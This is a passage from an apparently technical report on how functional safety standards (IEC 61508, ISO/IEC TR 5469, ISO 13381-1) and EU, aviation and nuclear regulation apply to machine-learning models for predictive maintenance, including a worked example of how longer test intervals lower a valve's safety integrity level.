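Outside aviation, the basic standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508. It applies to *safety functions*, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there, such as stopping a turbine that spins too fast. The standard has four *safety integrity levels* (SIL). For a function needed no more than once a year, each level limits the average chance that the function fails when needed. The last column of the table applies the earlier calculation for tests without a failure, at 95 percent confidence.

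| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Successful tests needed to show it |
|---|---|---:|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The oil-debris monitor was allowed to miss at most 1.9 percent of damaged bearings, which would be in the SIL 1 range. A miss rate in that range is not enough to meet SIL 1, because the limits mainly concern random hardware failures, such as a broken sensor. To control design and software errors, the standard also requires set methods of specification, development, testing and independent assessment. A learned model's missed faults are more like software errors, because the same readings always produce the same wrong answer.

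The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little guidance on machine learning. It advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above, and it has no method for assessing a trained network.

A model that only helps plan maintenance is usually outside a safety function, but it can still weaken one. Suppose a shutdown valve develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 2 per million hours, and technicians test it once a year. For a single valve, the average chance of failure when needed is roughly the fault rate multiplied by half the time between tests:

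0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.9 percent

This meets SIL 2. If the company trusts a prediction that the valve is healthy and tests it every two years instead, the chance rises to 1.8 percent, and the valve meets only SIL 1. The calculation could include the predictor's ability to find faults, but the company would then need evidence of that ability, because the predictor would be part of the safety argument even though it never closes the valve.

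ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, divides such roles into AI that makes decisions within a safety function, AI that supports the function without deciding, AI used only during development, and AI outside the function that may or may not affect it. The valve predictor would probably count as outside the function but able to affect it.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify, and no known set of methods would be sufficient for Class III. A small set of readable rules might belong in Class I, while a deep network would usually need at least the additional methods of Class II. The report sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements,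 guidance and examples.

ISO 13381-1, part of a series on condition monitoring of machines, covers prognostics. It gives general guidance on the prognosis process, including the data needed, failure modes, alarm and trip limits, the estimated time to failure and the confidence in that estimate. The standard helps companies describe forecasts consistently, but it does not set a tolerable rate of late predictions, and following it does not show that a model may replace a safety inspection.

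### When EU law treats a predictor as a safety component

Under the EU's AI Act, a *safety component* is one that fulfills a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A model that schedules the replacement of a conveyor bearing would not normally qualify if an error could at worst stop the conveyor. A model that shuts down a press before a part breaks would qualify. A model that replaces an inspection meant to protect workers could also qualify, because its failure could leave a dangerous part in use.

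The Act's main duties, which cover data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, apply to *high-risk* systems. Under the Act's product rule, a predictor that is a safety component is high-risk only if the product falls under one of the EU laws listed in the Act and needs an assessment by an independent body. A separate rule covers safety components used to run critical infrastructure, including water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. The Act's introductory text gives water-pressure monitoring as an example, so a predictor that protects a waterworks could be high-risk even if no product law applies.

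For machinery, approval depends partly on the new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Its definition of a safety component includes software sold separately to fulfill a safety function. The regulation requires independent assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and of such systems built into a machine. This wording clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service. It is less clear whether it covers a model that is trained once and then frozen, so a manufacturer should settle the question with an assessor early.

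Under the Act as passed in 2024, the high-risk duties apply to AI in products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines with practical examples. Manufacturers should check the current text of the Act and any later guidelines before planning around these dates.

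For aviation and rail, the Act requires EU lawmakers to take its high-risk duties into account when they write each sector's rules, rather than imposing those duties directly. EASA's 2025 proposal is part of that work.

In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators issued joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators advise companies to consider how much harm an AI failure could do and how much autonomy the system has, and to keep using established nuclear safety methods. The principles are not binding and do not include a test that would qualify a remaining-life model to replace an inspection.

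### Who approves what

The table compares the main routes to approval.

| Setting | Who approves | What triggers approval | Evidence required | Missing for learned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airline using AC 43-218 | FAA, for both the system's design and the airline's use of it | Using monitoring to judge airworthiness or change approved maintenance | Criticality, data and ground equipment standards, training, a plan for missing data | Required detection rate, rules for retraining and unfamiliar data |
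| Maintenance plan under MSG-3 | Regulators on the aircraft's maintenance review board | Replacing all or part of a classic task that does not affect safety | Enough warning time and an effective substitute | A method for measuring effectiveness |
| Aircraft function using ARP7122 | The aviation regulator, using SAE's checklist as support | Seeking airworthiness credit | Answers to nine questions, backed by older standards | How much evidence is enough, especially without an earlier inspection |
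| Industrial safety function under IEC 61508 | Usually the owner or manufacturer with an independent assessor, and a regulator in some industries | Relying on an electronic system to keep people safe | A safety integrity level, controlled development, testing | An accepted way to assess a trained network |
| Machinery sold in the EU | An independent body for self-evolving safety components, otherwise often the manufacturer | Selling a machine or safety component | A risk assessment and technical documentation | A clear rule for models that are frozen after training |
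| Nuclear plant | The national nuclear regulator | A change that affects the plant's approved safety case or license | Evidence in proportion to the possible harm | Binding criteria for AI |
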